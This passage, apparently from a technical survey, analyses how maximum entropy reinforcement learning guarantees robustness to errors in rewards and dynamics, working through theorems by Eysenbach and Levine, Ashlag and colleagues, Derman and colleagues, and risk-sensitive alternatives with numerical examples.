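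Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep both the temperature and the budget in their formulas, and remark that earlier work had left out one or the other. Their adversary may use any alteration for which

(1/β) log [ (1/n) Σₐ exp(βΔ(s,a)) ],

averaged over the states that the policy visits, is at most ε. In their table of guarantees, the worst-case average reward is the regularized value (with a uniform reference) minus ε, which agrees with the two-action calculation. The formula for the worst-case reward function in the same table lacks the constant (1/β) log n and needs it to produce that return.

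### Errors that affect a whole state

Ashlag and colleagues are mainly interested in a different bonus, for the entropy of the states that a policy visits. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, and let Δ̄(s) be the average error of the actions it takes there. With S states in all, the adversary must satisfy

(1/β) log [ (1/S) Σₛ exp(βΔ̄(s)) ] ≤ ε,

and the floor is the average reward minus (1/β) KL(d‖uniform) minus ε. The formula has the same form as before, but the adversary now balances states against each other, where previously it balanced the actions within a state.

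Suppose that every action in one state out of 100 is overrated by 3, and that β = 1. An entropy bonus on actions doesn't protect against this error, because every action in the state is overrated equally. A policy that spends half its time there loses 1.5, and the error uses the same amount of the budget. Under state entropy, the error uses only 0.17 of the budget, however often the policy visits the state. The rest of the protection comes from the penalty for concentrating on a few states, which is 1.61 if the policy spends the other half of its time evenly across the remaining 99 states. Together, the 0.17 and the 1.61 more than cover the loss of 1.5. Ashlag and colleagues describe the difference in terms of what the adversary knows. The worst-case reward depends only on the action probabilities in each state under policy entropy, and on the policy's visits to the whole state space under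 state entropy.

They also found that the state entropy set grows with the temperature when ε stays fixed. As the temperature approaches zero, the set shrinks to the rewards for which no state has an average error above ε. As the temperature grows without bound, the set expands to the rewards for which the errors, averaged over all the states, are at most ε. With two states and ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower each state's reward by 0.5 in either limit, but it can lower one state's reward by 1 and leave the other unchanged only in the high-temperature limit.

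Ashlag and colleagues proved this for state entropy and expected something similar for policy entropy. A direct calculation confirms it for the KL penalty. As β grows, (1/β) log Σₐ π0(a) exp(βΔ(a)) approaches the largest error of any action with nonzero probability under the reference policy, and as β falls to zero it approaches the average error under that policy. Brekelmans and colleagues' plots for two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8 show the same two limits. At β = 0.1 the boundary of the set is almost a straight line, so the adversary can trade one reward against the other at a nearly constant rate. As β increases, the boundary bends towards a right-angled corner, where raising one reward does not let the adversary lower the other any further.

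Both limits of β are of little use to a designer. As β → ∞, the set covers only errors that overrate no action by more than ε, and any policy loses at most ε under those errors. As β → 0, the penalty (1/β) KL(π‖π0) becomes infinite for every policy except the reference, so only the reference has a guaranteed minimum reward.

The sets differ in what they constrain, in the floor that comes with them and in whether they include the reward used in training.

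| Set | Constraint on the errors | Floor | Includes the training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy (Eysenbach and Levine, at ε = 0) | sum of exp(βΔ) over actions at most 1 | reward plus entropy bonus | no |
| KL penalty (Brekelmans and colleagues) | average of exp(βΔ) under π0 at most 1 | regularized value | yes |
| Separate intervals (Derman and colleagues) | Δ at most (1/β) log(π/π0) for each action | regularized value | only if π = π0 |
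| Policy entropy with a budget (Ashlag and colleagues) | (1/β) log of the average of exp(βΔ) over actions, averaged over visits, at most ε | regularized value minus ε | yes |
| State entropy with a budget (Ashlag and colleagues) | (1/β) log of the average of exp(βΔ̄) over states at most ε | reward minus (1/β) KL(d‖uniform) minus ε | yes |

### A price for every error

A designer who worries about a particular error wants to know what it would cost, whether or not it belongs to some set. The constraint for the KL penalty gives the answer after one small change. Take any error Δ in a single decision and define

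c = (1/β) log E_π0[ exp(βΔ) ],

where the average is over actions drawn from the reference policy. If we subtract c from every error, the exponential average becomes exactly 1, so the shifted error Δ − c satisfies the constraint. The duality result then limits its average under π to (1/β) KL(π‖π0). Adding c back gives

E_π[r'] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) − (1/β) log E_π0[ exp(βΔ) ].

The last term is the penalty for the error. The inequality holds for every policy, every error and every positive β, but it gives no finite lower bound if the exponential average is infinite. The penalty doesn't depend on π, and the maximum entropy policy maximizes the rest of the right side, so it has the highest lower bound whatever the error is. A budget of ε lets the adversary choose any error with a penalty of at most ε.

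In a long task, the penalty for a reward error applies in every state visited, with the usual discounting. A penalty of 0.14 per step adds up to about 14 over a whole task if γ = 0.99. The total also depends on the policy, because the policy affects which states are visited. A policy with a slightly lower regularized value can therefore have a higher floor against a given error if it avoids the states where that error's penalty is large.

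The guaranteed floor can drop by much more than the real loss, because the drop depends on the reference policy's actions, not the trained policy's. In an example from Eysenbach and Levine, the action is a number between −10 and 10, and the reward falls with the square of its distance from a target. The adversary moves the target by δ and halves the penalty for missing it. With β = 1, a uniform reference and a target well inside the range, the floor drops by about δ² − 2.08. (Their published formula adds log 20, from the length of the range, but a normalized reference requires subtracting it.) This drop is zero or negative for shifts of up to 1.44, so the original floor covers them. Halving the penalty offsets these shifts by making distant actions much less bad than they were in training.

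Now suppose that the adversary moves the target from 0 to 1 and leaves the penalty unchanged. The maximum entropy policy stays close to the old target and loses 1 unit of reward on average. This change counts as an error of size 17.3, because the training reward is too high by 21 at the far end of the action range. The uniform reference gives those actions the same weight as any others, even though the trained policy almost never takes them.

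### One overrated action among a thousand

Consider a decision with 1,000 actions and a uniform reference, where the training reward is correct except that it overrates one action. If the error is x, its price is

(1/β) log( 1 + (exp(βx) − 1)/1000 ).

At β = 1, the penalty is 0.14 for an error of 5 and 13.1 for an error of 20, so quadrupling the error increases the penalty more than ninetyfold. The penalty starts to grow quickly at around x = (log 1000)/β, which is 6.9 at β = 1. The other 999 actions dilute errors well below this point, but for errors well above it the penalty is roughly x − 6.9, so each further unit of error adds nearly one unit to the penalty.

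A higher temperature moves this point up. At β = 0.1 it lies at 69, and the error of 20 counts for only 0.06. At this temperature, however, the policy can earn little reward. Suppose that one of the other actions, A, is truly worth 10, while the overrated action, B, and the remaining 998 actions are worth nothing.

| β | Error on B | Price of the error | Certified floor | True return of the policy |
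|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 9.51 |
| 1 | 20 | 13.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With the small error and β = 1, the policy takes action A 95% of the time. The floor of 3.01 is far below the true return of 9.51, mainly because the KL penalty for concentrating on one action out of 1,000 is large. With the large error, the policy takes B almost every time and earns nothing. At β = 0.1 the error hardly matters because the policy hardly responds to the reward. It takes A about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% if it chose at random. Even with a correct reward, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the return from 9.57 to 0.03.

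No intermediate temperature makes the policy perform well under the large error. B has a higher training reward than A, so the policy takes B more often than A at every temperature. At the best temperature, β ≈ 0.35, the policy earns 0.16 out of a possible 10.

A different reference policy reduces the loss far more. If the designers distrust B, they can give it a reference probability of one in a billion and share the rest equally among the other actions. At β = 1, the error of 20 then lowers the policy's reward by 0.40 instead of 13.09, and the policy earns 9.37. The designers need to suspect B before training, but they don't need to know the size of the error or B's true reward.

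## The theorem on changed dynamics and what it certifies

A well-chosen reference policy can reduce the damage from a suspected error in the reward, but it doesn't help if the real table has more friction than the simulated one. Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper has a separate theorem for errors in the dynamics. The paper has been influential. Zhang and colleagues list robustness, better exploration and a smoother optimization problem as the common explanations of why maximum entropy training works, and they cite this paper for robustness. The proof gives a valid guarantee once a missing term is restored, but the strongest bound in the proof doesn't involve entropy.

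### The statement

The theorem concerns episodes of T steps in which later rewards count in full. The weight on entropy is 1, and every reward must be positive. P stands for the nominal dynamics and P' for the dynamics that the adversary substitutes. To prepare for the adversary, the program trains on a transformed reward in place of r:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H[s'|s,a].

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which measures how unpredictable the result of the action is. The logarithm makes the transformed reward pessimistic. It turns a reward close to zero into a large negative number, while doubling a reward that is already high adds little. If the noise is the same in every state, the next-state entropy is constant and does not affect training.

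Eysenbach and Levine measure the adversary's change in a state s by

D(s) = log Σₐ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) / P'(s'|s,a),

with integrals in place of the sums when states and actions are continuous. The total of D along an episode, averaged over what the policy does under the nominal dynamics, may not exceed the budget ε. As with rewards, the adversary may make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

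Write J_ent for the expected return plus the entropy bonus. According to the theorem, some positive ε exists for which every P' in the set satisfies

J_ent(π; P', r) ≥ T exp( J_ent(π; P, r̄) ).

A corollary replaces the limit on the total with a limit of ε/T on D(s) in every state. This gives a smaller set of dynamics, but a designer can write it down without knowing the policy.

The phrase "some positive ε" doesn't specify how large the set is. Eysenbach and Levine recognized that a tiny or zero ε would make the result vacuous, so they added Lemma 4.3, which states that for discrete states, ε is at least the expected total entropy of the policy's actions over the episode. They base their advice to raise the temperature for more robustness on this lemma.

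### From changed dynamics to a changed reward

The proof uses importance weights to relate the return under P', where the program has never acted, to quantities under P, where it trained. In an average taken under P, each trajectory is weighted by the ratio of its probability under P' to its probability under P, so a trajectory that is twice as likely under P' gets a weight of 2. The policy is the same in both cases, so its probabilities cancel, and the weight is the product of the ratios P'/P over the T transitions. The weighted average misses any transitions that are possible under P' but impossible under P. Since all rewards are positive, this omission can only lower the bound.

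Eysenbach and Levine next apply Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms), first to the average over trajectories. This turns the product of ratios into a sum in which each transition contributes log P' − log P. The change in the dynamics can then be treated as a change in the reward, as if the adversary had subtracted Δ = log P − log P' from the reward at each step.

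They then use the inequality a second time, on the average reward within a trajectory. The result is

J(π; P', r) ≥ T exp( (1/T) E[ Σₜ log r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[ Σₜ KL( P(·|sₜ,aₜ) ‖ P'(·|sₜ,aₜ) ) ] ),

where both expectations are under the nominal dynamics. The left side is the ordinary return, without an entropy bonus. With discrete actions the bonus is never negative, so the bound also holds for J_ent.

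Each use of Jensen's inequality loosens the lower bound. If two equally likely trajectories have returns of 1 and 9, the average is 5, but the exponential of the average logarithm is only 3. The second use has the same effect on rewards within a trajectory. Rewards of 5 and 5 give the full total of 10, while rewards of 1 and 9 give only 6. A policy with steady rewards therefore gets a better lower bound than one that earns the same return from a few large rewards.

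This intermediate line is already a guarantee for changed dynamics. It holds for every policy, including a deterministic one, and for every P', without a budget or a special set. If the dynamics stay the same, the KL term is zero and the only losses come from Jensen's inequality. If the KL divergence from P to P' is at most κ at every step, the lower bound is T exp(−κT) times a factor that depends only on the average log reward. Maximizing this bound means maximizing the expected sum of log r, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a deterministic solution, so the proof so far gives no reason to act randomly.

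### Where the entropy comes in

Entropy appears when Eysenbach and Levine replace the KL divergence with a larger quantity. Fix a state and consider the joint distribution ρ(a,s') = π(a|s)P(s'|s,a) of the next action and next state. The expression exp(Δ(a,s') − D(s)) also sums to 1 over actions and next states, so it can play the part of the forecast in the log-loss game. No forecast has a lower average loss than the entropy of what it predicts, and hence

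E[Δ] ≤ D(s) − H(ρ), where H(ρ) = H(π(·|s)) + E[ H[s'|s,a] ].

The left side is the KL divergence from P to P', averaged over the policy's actions. Substituting the right side into the intermediate line and using the limit on the total of D gives

J(π; P', r) ≥ T exp( J_ent(π; P, r̄) − ε ).

This differs from the published theorem by the term −ε, which Eysenbach and Levine dropped through the same mistake as in their theorem on rewards.

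Omitting −ε matters more here because the budget appears inside an exponential. Take a task with two states and two actions, in which every transition has probability 1/2 and every reward is 1. Over ten steps the return is 10 under any dynamics. For a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, the entropy of the action and the entropy of the next state are both log 2 per step, so the published lower bound is 10 × 4¹⁰, or about 10 million. The quantity it is supposed to bound, which includes the entropy bonus, is 16.9. In this task D is at least log 4 in each state, so the set is empty until the budget reaches 10 log 4 = 13.9, where it contains only the nominal dynamics. The published inequality therefore fails for every budget at which the set is nonempty. With −ε restored and a budget of 10 log 4, the lower bound is exactly 10.

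The published proof also has a gap in the step before entropy appears. The adversary's transition probabilities P' must sum to 1 for each state and action. Eysenbach and Levine argue that this requirement makes no difference, because adding a constant c(s,a) to any Δ can satisfy it without changing the objective. But they move c(s,a) outside the sum or integral over actions in D, as though c didn't depend on the action. It generally does, so the objective changes.

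The lower bound still holds. Dropping the requirement lets the adversary also choose functions that aren't probabilities. Its minimum can only fall, so a bound that holds against this stronger adversary also holds against the real one. But the claim that the two problems have the same solution fails. They can have the same solution only if Δ equals log ρ plus a constant for each state, which means that P'(s'|s,a) is proportional to 1/π(a|s) and doesn't depend on s'. When every next state is possible under P, this is a valid distribution only if the policy is uniform, and P' then sends the program to a uniformly random state whatever it does. For any other policy or any other change, the step from KL divergence to entropy weakens the guarantee.

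### Which dynamics belong to the set

The definition of D has the odd consequence that leaving the dynamics unchanged uses up a large budget. If P' = P, every ratio in the double sum is 1, so D(s) is the logarithm of the number of terms. When every next state is possible, this is log(|A||S|), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states.

This is unusual, because in the standard formulation that Grand-Clément describes, the uncertainty set might contain all transition probabilities within ε of an estimate, which always includes the estimate itself. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a KL-divergence ball around the nominal dynamics. *DR-SAC* (2025) does the same in a version of soft actor-critic that keeps the entropy bonus and adds protection against changed dynamics as a separate component.

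The policy's entropy and the next-state entropy can together reach log(|A||S|), enough to offset the penalty D for unchanged dynamics, but in practice they rarely come close. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, suppose each move works as intended 95% of the time and otherwise sends the program to a random square. For unchanged dynamics, D is log 400 = 5.99 per step. Even a completely random policy has an action entropy of only 1.39, and the next-state entropy is 0.42. The remaining 4.18 shrinks the lower bound by a factor of 65 at every step, although nothing in the environment has changed. The penalty in the direct KL bound is zero in this case.

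With discrete states, P' never exceeds 1, so each ratio P/P' is at least P, and the ratios for one action sum to at least 1. Any valid dynamics therefore use at least log|A| of the budget per step. The policy's entropy is at most log|A|, so a budget equal to the minimum in Lemma 4.3 is too small to admit any dynamics unless the policy is uniform and the transitions are deterministic. The lemma's derivation also contains a smaller error. Eysenbach and Levine write the average of −log P' under P as the entropy of P', but it is a cross-entropy. The inequality still holds because the cross-entropy is also non-negative for discrete states.

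With the term −ε restored, Eysenbach and Levine's advice to raise the temperature has a drawback, because each additional unit of budget divides the floor by e, or about 2.7. A more random policy raises J_ent, which can offset some of this reduction, but only by recovering what was lost in replacing the KL divergence.

A change that makes a possible transition impossible lies outside the set at every budget, because P' = 0 in the denominator makes D infinite. This excludes many of the changes that roboticists worry about. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to exactly one next state. If the real table has slightly more friction, the puck ends up somewhere else, so the simulator's next state has probability zero. Adding an obstacle has the same effect wherever the policy used to push the puck through the space it occupies. The KL divergence is also infinite in these cases, so the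 direct bound gives a floor of zero too.

Neither bound therefore captures the intuition about many routes, but a simpler argument does. Trajectories that never use an altered transition are equally likely before and after the change. Since all rewards are positive, the policy still earns at least what it used to earn on those trajectories. In the earlier example with two routes, a policy that uses both equally therefore keeps at least half of its return. This bound favours policies that spread their trajectories over different routes, but a policy can have high entropy at every step and still send nearly all of its trajectories through the same gap.

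Eysenbach and Levine also extend their theorem to simultaneous changes in reward and dynamics by appending the reward to the program's observation. The reward then becomes part of the next state, so an adversary who controls the dynamics also controls the reward. The same limitation applies, so the extension is informative only for rewards that were already noisy. If the reward was a fixed function of the state and action, any other value had probability zero in training, and changing the reward puts the new problem outside the set.

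### The linear-Gaussian example

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the set with a task in which the state and the action are single numbers between −10 and 10. The next state follows a normal distribution with mean As + Ba and standard deviation 1, where A and B are fixed numbers, and the reward is s². The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by b. They find that such a change belongs to the set if

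b²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε,

which puts the cost at b²/2 + 5.65 per step.

The published constant is too large. The ratio of the two normal densities should have a factor of √2, but the published calculation has 2, and the integral that follows introduces an extra factor of 2. The correct term is log √(8π), not log(8√π). If we ignore effects near the edges of the state range, each step counts b²/2 + 4.61 against the adversary's limit, so the adversary can change the dynamics somewhat more than the paper suggests.

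The policy can offset only part of this. Its actions have an entropy of at most log 20 = 3.00, and a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has an entropy of 1.42, so the total is at most 4.41. Even with b = 0 and a completely random policy, the cost exceeds the entropy by 0.19 per step. With b = 1 the shortfall is 0.69, which is log 2, so each step halves the floor and ten steps divide it by 1,024. The KL divergence between the same two normal distributions is b²/4 + 0.10, which is half the shortfall for every b, so with b = 1 the direct bound falls by a factor of only 32 over ten steps.

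A random policy is also the most favourable case for the entropy bound. A policy that has learned where the good actions are might instead choose uniformly from an interval one tenth as wide as the full range. Its entropy is then lower by log 10, so the entropy bound shrinks the floor by a further factor of ten at every step, while the direct bound shrinks it by the same factor as before. The table gives the factors by which the two bounds shrink the floor over ten steps, relative to a direct bound with unchanged dynamics.

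| Shift in the mean (b) | Direct KL bound | Entropy bound, random policy | Entropy bound, policy using a tenth of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 24 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | 58,000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Neither bound is very useful for a shift of two standard deviations at every step, but the choice of bound matters a great deal for smaller shifts. The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from the policy's precision, which does not depend on how far the dynamics have moved.

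The increase in the standard deviation matters. If the adversary shifts the mean and leaves the noise alone, the ratio P/P' grows exponentially on one side of the distribution. Eysenbach and Levine note in their appendix that the penalty would then be infinite, and that the adversary must choose noisier dynamics. On the bounded range of the example, the penalty is finite but very large. For b = 1 and a mean in the middle of the range, it is about 13.5 per step, and even a random policy's floor shrinks by a factor of almost 9,000 at each step, compared with 1.6 for the direct bound. In a blog post about the paper, Eysenbach omits the condition that the dynamics be noisier and describes the set, for linear-Gaussian dynamics, as all changes that move the expected next state by less than ε. A reader could easily conclude that the theorem covers a robot whose arm consistently lands a little to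 the left, although the theorem handles that kind of change worst.

### Training on the pessimistic reward

To train a policy using the theorem, a designer has to use r̄ instead of the original reward. The factor 1/T in r̄ weakens the effect of each step's reward in long episodes. If the next-state entropy is constant, training on (1/T) log r with an entropy weight of 1 gives the same policy as training on log r at a temperature of T. Suppose one step of an episode offers a choice between rewards of 10 and 1 that has no effect on later steps. The policy takes the better action with probability 0.91 in a one-step episode, but only 0.506 in a 100-step episode. In long episodes, the policy can strongly prefer an action only if its consequences add up over many steps.

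In the discussion after the theorem, Eysenbach and Levine write the training reward without the factor 1/T. That version gives a less random policy, but the policy no longer maximizes the lower bound they proved. Most users train soft actor-critic on the original reward, which maximizes neither version. To apply the theorem to the resulting policy, one has to treat the training reward as r̄ and solve for the reward that the theorem covers. If next-state entropy is constant, that reward is proportional to the exponential of T times the training reward. For ten steps, an advantage of 1 in the training reward becomes a factor of 22,000 in the reward that the theorem covers.

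The requirement of positive rewards creates another difficulty. In the puck task, each step away from the target has a reward of −1 and each step on the target has a reward of 0, so the logarithm is undefined. A designer can add a constant to every reward and subtract it from the total at the end, but the floor depends on the constant. In a ten-step episode where the policy reaches the target after two steps, the return is −2. With unchanged dynamics, adding 2 to every reward gives a direct bound of −2.6. Adding 1.001 gives −7.5, because the two early steps now have rewards of 0.001, and the logarithm of 0.001 is a large negative number. For larger changes in the dynamics, the smaller constant can give the higher floor, because the KL term has a smaller total to shrink.

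Eysenbach and Levine name two limitations of their analysis. One is that their set differs from those in earlier work, such as sets based on KL divergence. They leave open how the two kinds are related and whether maximum entropy policies are robust to the standard kind. The other limitation is the next-state entropy in r̄. It is harmless when the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise the designer has to estimate it, which is hard in a complex environment. It also has the strange effect of rewarding the program for actions with unpredictable results. Eysenbach and Levine present maximum entropy training as a simple robust method and don't claim it is the best.

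The theorem's proof answers part of the first question. The inequality between the KL divergence and D − H shows that every P' in the theorem's set lies within a limited average KL divergence of P, while the plain shift of the mean shows that the converse is false. For dynamics within such a limit, the direct bound already provides a floor for any policy.

### A version based on where the policy goes

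Ashlag and colleagues repair several of these problems in their theorem on state entropy. They compare the share of time d(s) that a policy spends in each state under the nominal dynamics with its share d'(s) under the altered dynamics, and require

(1/β) log [ (1/S) Σₛ ( d(s)/d'(s) )^β ] ≤ ε,

where S is the number of states. With positive rewards, the average reward under P' is then at least

exp( E[log r] − (1/β) KL(d‖uniform) − ε ).

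Dividing by S gives unchanged dynamics a cost of zero.

The floor also no longer shrinks with every step. Suppose a policy divides its time evenly between two states and the altered dynamics change the split to 75% and 25%. At β = 1 the penalty is log(4/3) = 0.29, and the floor falls by 25%, however long the task lasts. The proof again uses a direct bound as an intermediate step, with the KL divergence from d to d' replacing the sum over transitions. That bound falls by only 13%. However, the designer has to know how a change in friction or an obstacle would alter how often the policy visits each state, and finding this out may require running the policy under the new dynamics.

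Ashlag and colleagues use the same derivation to study the effect of adding a bonus for action entropy at the same temperature. The set stays the same, because the policy's action probabilities cancel from the ratio of visits, but the floor falls by a factor that depends on how far the policy is from choosing actions uniformly. At β = 1, the floor for a policy that always takes the same one of four actions falls to a quarter of its former value. Ashlag and colleagues don't claim that either bound is tight, and in their experiments policy entropy often helped despite the weaker guarantee.

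## Why entropy alone cannot solve the dynamics problem, and what can

Entropy gives the exact worst-case return when the rewards change but only lower bounds when the dynamics change, and Ashlag and colleagues proved that no derivation can turn these bounds into an equality. To match the damage done by changed dynamics, a penalty has to depend on what the agent stands to lose, and entropy doesn't depend on that.

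### A task in which the dynamics don't matter

Let Ω(π, P) be any bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics. Policy entropy and state entropy are both of this kind. Ashlag and colleagues ask whether some set of dynamics satisfies

min over P' in the set of J(π; P', r) = J(π; P, r) + Ω(π, P)

for every policy, every nominal P and every reward. The set may depend on π and P, but not on r. Their answer is that no such set exists unless Ω is zero everywhere.

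To prove this, suppose the agent receives the same reward c at every step, whatever it does. Its return is then c/(1 − γ) under any dynamics, so the adversary can't lower it. The left side and J(π; P, r) both equal c/(1 − γ), so Ω(π, P) must be zero for every π and P. The argument doesn't apply to the reward theorem because an adversary who controls the reward can lower a constant reward.

The same conflict appears in less extreme tasks, where the rewards aren't constant. Doubling all the rewards doubles every policy's worst-case return, so the best policy for a given set of dynamics stays the same. The maximum entropy policy changes, because the entropy bonus doesn't double. In the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 1, with β = 1, the probability of the better action rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Unless several policies tie, maximum entropy RL with a fixed temperature therefore can't find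 the best policy for a fixed set of dynamics at both reward scales.

The theorem rules out only exact equality, so lower bounds are still possible. The state entropy bound of Ashlag and colleagues remains valid when the reward is constant, but it must be loose. Suppose every reward is 10 and a policy spends 90% of its time in one of two states. With β = 1 and a budget of zero, the bound guarantees an average reward of 6.9, although the policy earns 10 under any dynamics.

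### How entropy can worsen the bad outcomes

Ashlag and colleagues also show that entropy can make an agent's worst outcomes worse, without limit. They measure these outcomes by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For any temperature, fraction and gap, they construct a task in which the maximum entropy policy's CVaR is lower than the ordinary optimal policy's by at least that gap.

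The task is a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average return. For example, the safe action might always return 10, while the gamble returns −1,000 with probability 0.1 and about 122 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. Ordinary training produces a policy that always takes the safe action. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the maximum entropy policy gambles with probability 0.475, because the two average returns differ by only 0.1. Its average return is still 9.95, but its CVaR, the average over its worst 10% of outcomes, is −470. If the loss is changed to −10,000 and the prize is raised to keep the gamble's average at 9.9, the policy stays the same and its CVaR falls to about −4,700.

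Ordinary training does well here only because the safe action has a slightly higher average. If the gamble averaged 10.1, the ordinarily trained policy would take it every time and have a CVaR of −1,000, compared with −520 for the maximum entropy policy. Neither objective accounts for how bad the bad outcomes are, so either can produce the better CVaR.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) show in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the expected result under the worst errors in the modelled dynamics within a budget. When CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes, these errors may make any outcome up to ten times as likely. In the example, they raise the gamble's chance of losing from 0.1 to 1. The policy then receives −1,000 with probability 0.475 and 10 otherwise, which again averages about −470.

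### What is at stake in a transition

If the dynamics change from P to P' for one step, the value of taking action a in state s changes by

γ Σₛ' [ P'(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a) ] V(s'),

where V(s') is the value of the next state. Only differences between the values matter. If all the next states are equally good, the changes in probability cancel.

In the puck task, the reward is −1 for each step the puck is away from the target. Suppose a push normally leaves the puck in a state with value −5. If a worn gripper makes the puck stop a little short in 10% of pushes, in a state with value −6, the expected return falls by about 0.1. If the puck instead falls off the table in 10% of pushes and can't be recovered, the next state has value −100 at γ = 0.99, and the expected return falls by about 9.4. The policy and its entropy are the same in both cases.

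Derman and colleagues derived a penalty that includes these values. Let e(s',a) be the adversary's change to the probability of reaching s' after action a, and let the list of all these changes in state s have a Euclidean length of at most ρ_P. The change in value, averaged over the policy's actions, is

γ Σₐ Σₛ' π(a|s) e(s',a) V(s').

This is the product, entry by entry, of the list of changes and a list with entries π(a|s)V(s'). The sum is lowest when the first list points in exactly the opposite direction to the second. The second list has length ‖π‖‖V‖, where ‖π‖ is the length of the list of action probabilities in s and ‖V‖ the length of the list of values of all states. The greatest possible loss is therefore γρ_P‖π‖‖V‖. Adding the earlier penalty ρ‖π‖ for reward errors of length up to ρ gives

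‖π‖ ( ρ + γ ρ_P ‖V‖ ).

Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularized process because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. Here V is the worst-case value, which already includes the penalty, so an algorithm has to update V and the penalty together until they are consistent.

The penalty has a defect that the constant-reward test brings out. The adversary's changes need not sum to zero, so it may simply delete some of the probability, as though the agent sometimes vanished and earned nothing more. Even a constant V then incurs a penalty. If the changes for each action must sum to zero, subtracting the average value from V makes no difference to the loss, and the length of V minus its average replaces ‖V‖. Take two states, an agent that always chooses the same action, γ = 0.9 and ρ_P = 0.05:

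| Values of the two states | Penalty as published | Penalty when changes sum to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.64 | 0 |

The published penalty rises as the danger from a wrong transition disappears. Derman, Men and colleagues (*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, 2023) note that Kumar and colleagues have since restricted the adversary to valid probabilities, which makes the policies less conservative but takes more computation.

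The theory also limits the size of the set. One condition, which ensures that repeated updates converge, requires ρ_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S) for S states, or about 0.001 for 100 states and γ = 0.99. Derman and colleagues state a second condition as a minimum over pairs of unit vectors and say its interpretation is unclear. Since all the vectors and probabilities are non-negative, the minimum is the smallest transition probability from a given state. The condition stops the adversary from pushing any probability below zero, and it allows no change where some next state is impossible. In a grid world, most squares cannot be reached in a single step, so the grid-world experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

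The penalty's great advantage is speed. A standard robust algorithm solves a minimization problem over the dynamics at every update, while the penalty only requires computing the norm of a vector. Derman and colleagues measured the following times.

| Computation | No protection | Value-dependent penalty | Robust solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy, 5 × 5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
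| Finding the best policy, 5 × 5 grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning step, 10 × 10 grid | 1.2 μs | 7.7 μs | 30,000 μs |
| One learning step with a neural network, balancing a pole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

In the first row, the penalty and the robust solver gave the same values. With neural networks, where the program must estimate ‖V‖ from a sample of stored states, the saving shrinks to a factor of about nine. The factors in the thousands are partly due to the use of a general-purpose solver. For some other sets, such as those that limit the sum of the absolute changes, specialized algorithms need only slightly more work than an ordinary update.

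### Pessimism from an exponential

An older way to make an agent cautious is to apply an exponential to its return. Let p be the probabilities of the possible returns R under the nominal dynamics, and let θ be a positive number. Then

−(1/θ) log E_p[ exp(−θR) ] = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }.

The left side is a risk-sensitive objective, in which low returns weigh far more than high ones. On the right, an adversary replaces p with q and incurs a penalty for the difference. The proof is the same rearrangement that produced the maximum entropy policy, with the sign reversed. The adversary's best choice is q(R) ∝ p(R) exp(−θR), which makes low returns more likely.

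Suppose the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 9, but the risk-sensitive value at θ = 1 is only 2.30. The adversary cuts the probability of a return of 10 to 0.04%, and the penalty for that change makes up nearly all of the 2.30.

The identity gives a floor for any change in the dynamics:

E_q[R] ≥ −(1/θ) log E_p[ exp(−θR) ] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p).

If the true probability of success is 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.044 and the true mean is 8. The floor is 2.26 at θ = 1, 7.97 at θ = 0.1 and exactly 8 at θ = 0.081. The floor is therefore tight if the designer matches θ to the size of the error, but far below the true mean if θ is too large.

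The new inequality uses KL(P'‖P), whereas the direct bound for changed dynamics used KL(P‖P'). The direction matters for obstacles, which make KL(P‖P') infinite but can leave KL(P'‖P) finite. In the example, removing the chance of success altogether gives KL(P'‖P) = log 10 = 2.30. The new inequality therefore covers an obstacle on the table, provided that the simulator gave some probability to the puck stopping where the obstacle stops it. It gives no finite lower bound if the real dynamics produce a state that had zero probability in the simulator.

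For a whole task, one can apply the identity step by step. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved in 2012 that minimizing the expected exponential of the total cost is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case expected cost, with a KL charge on every altered transition. (The printed formula multiplies the KL term by the risk parameter where it should divide by it.) With rewards in place of costs, the value of an action becomes

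r(s,a) − (1/θ) log E[ exp(−θV(s')) ].

For small θ, the last term is approximately the mean of the next states' values minus θ/2 times their variance, so it imposes no penalty if those values are all equal. Osogami also proved a stepwise version of the CVaR result, in which applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to letting the adversary multiply each transition probability by at most a fixed factor. Both objectives suit the case where only the dynamics are uncertain, and neither requires a random policy.

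### When inference makes an agent optimistic

Reversing the sign of θ turns the minimum into a maximum:

(1/θ) log E_p[ exp(θR) ] = max over q of { E_q[R] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }.

At θ = 1 the example now has a value of 9.89, above the mean of 9. The agent acts as though the dynamics had changed in its favour.

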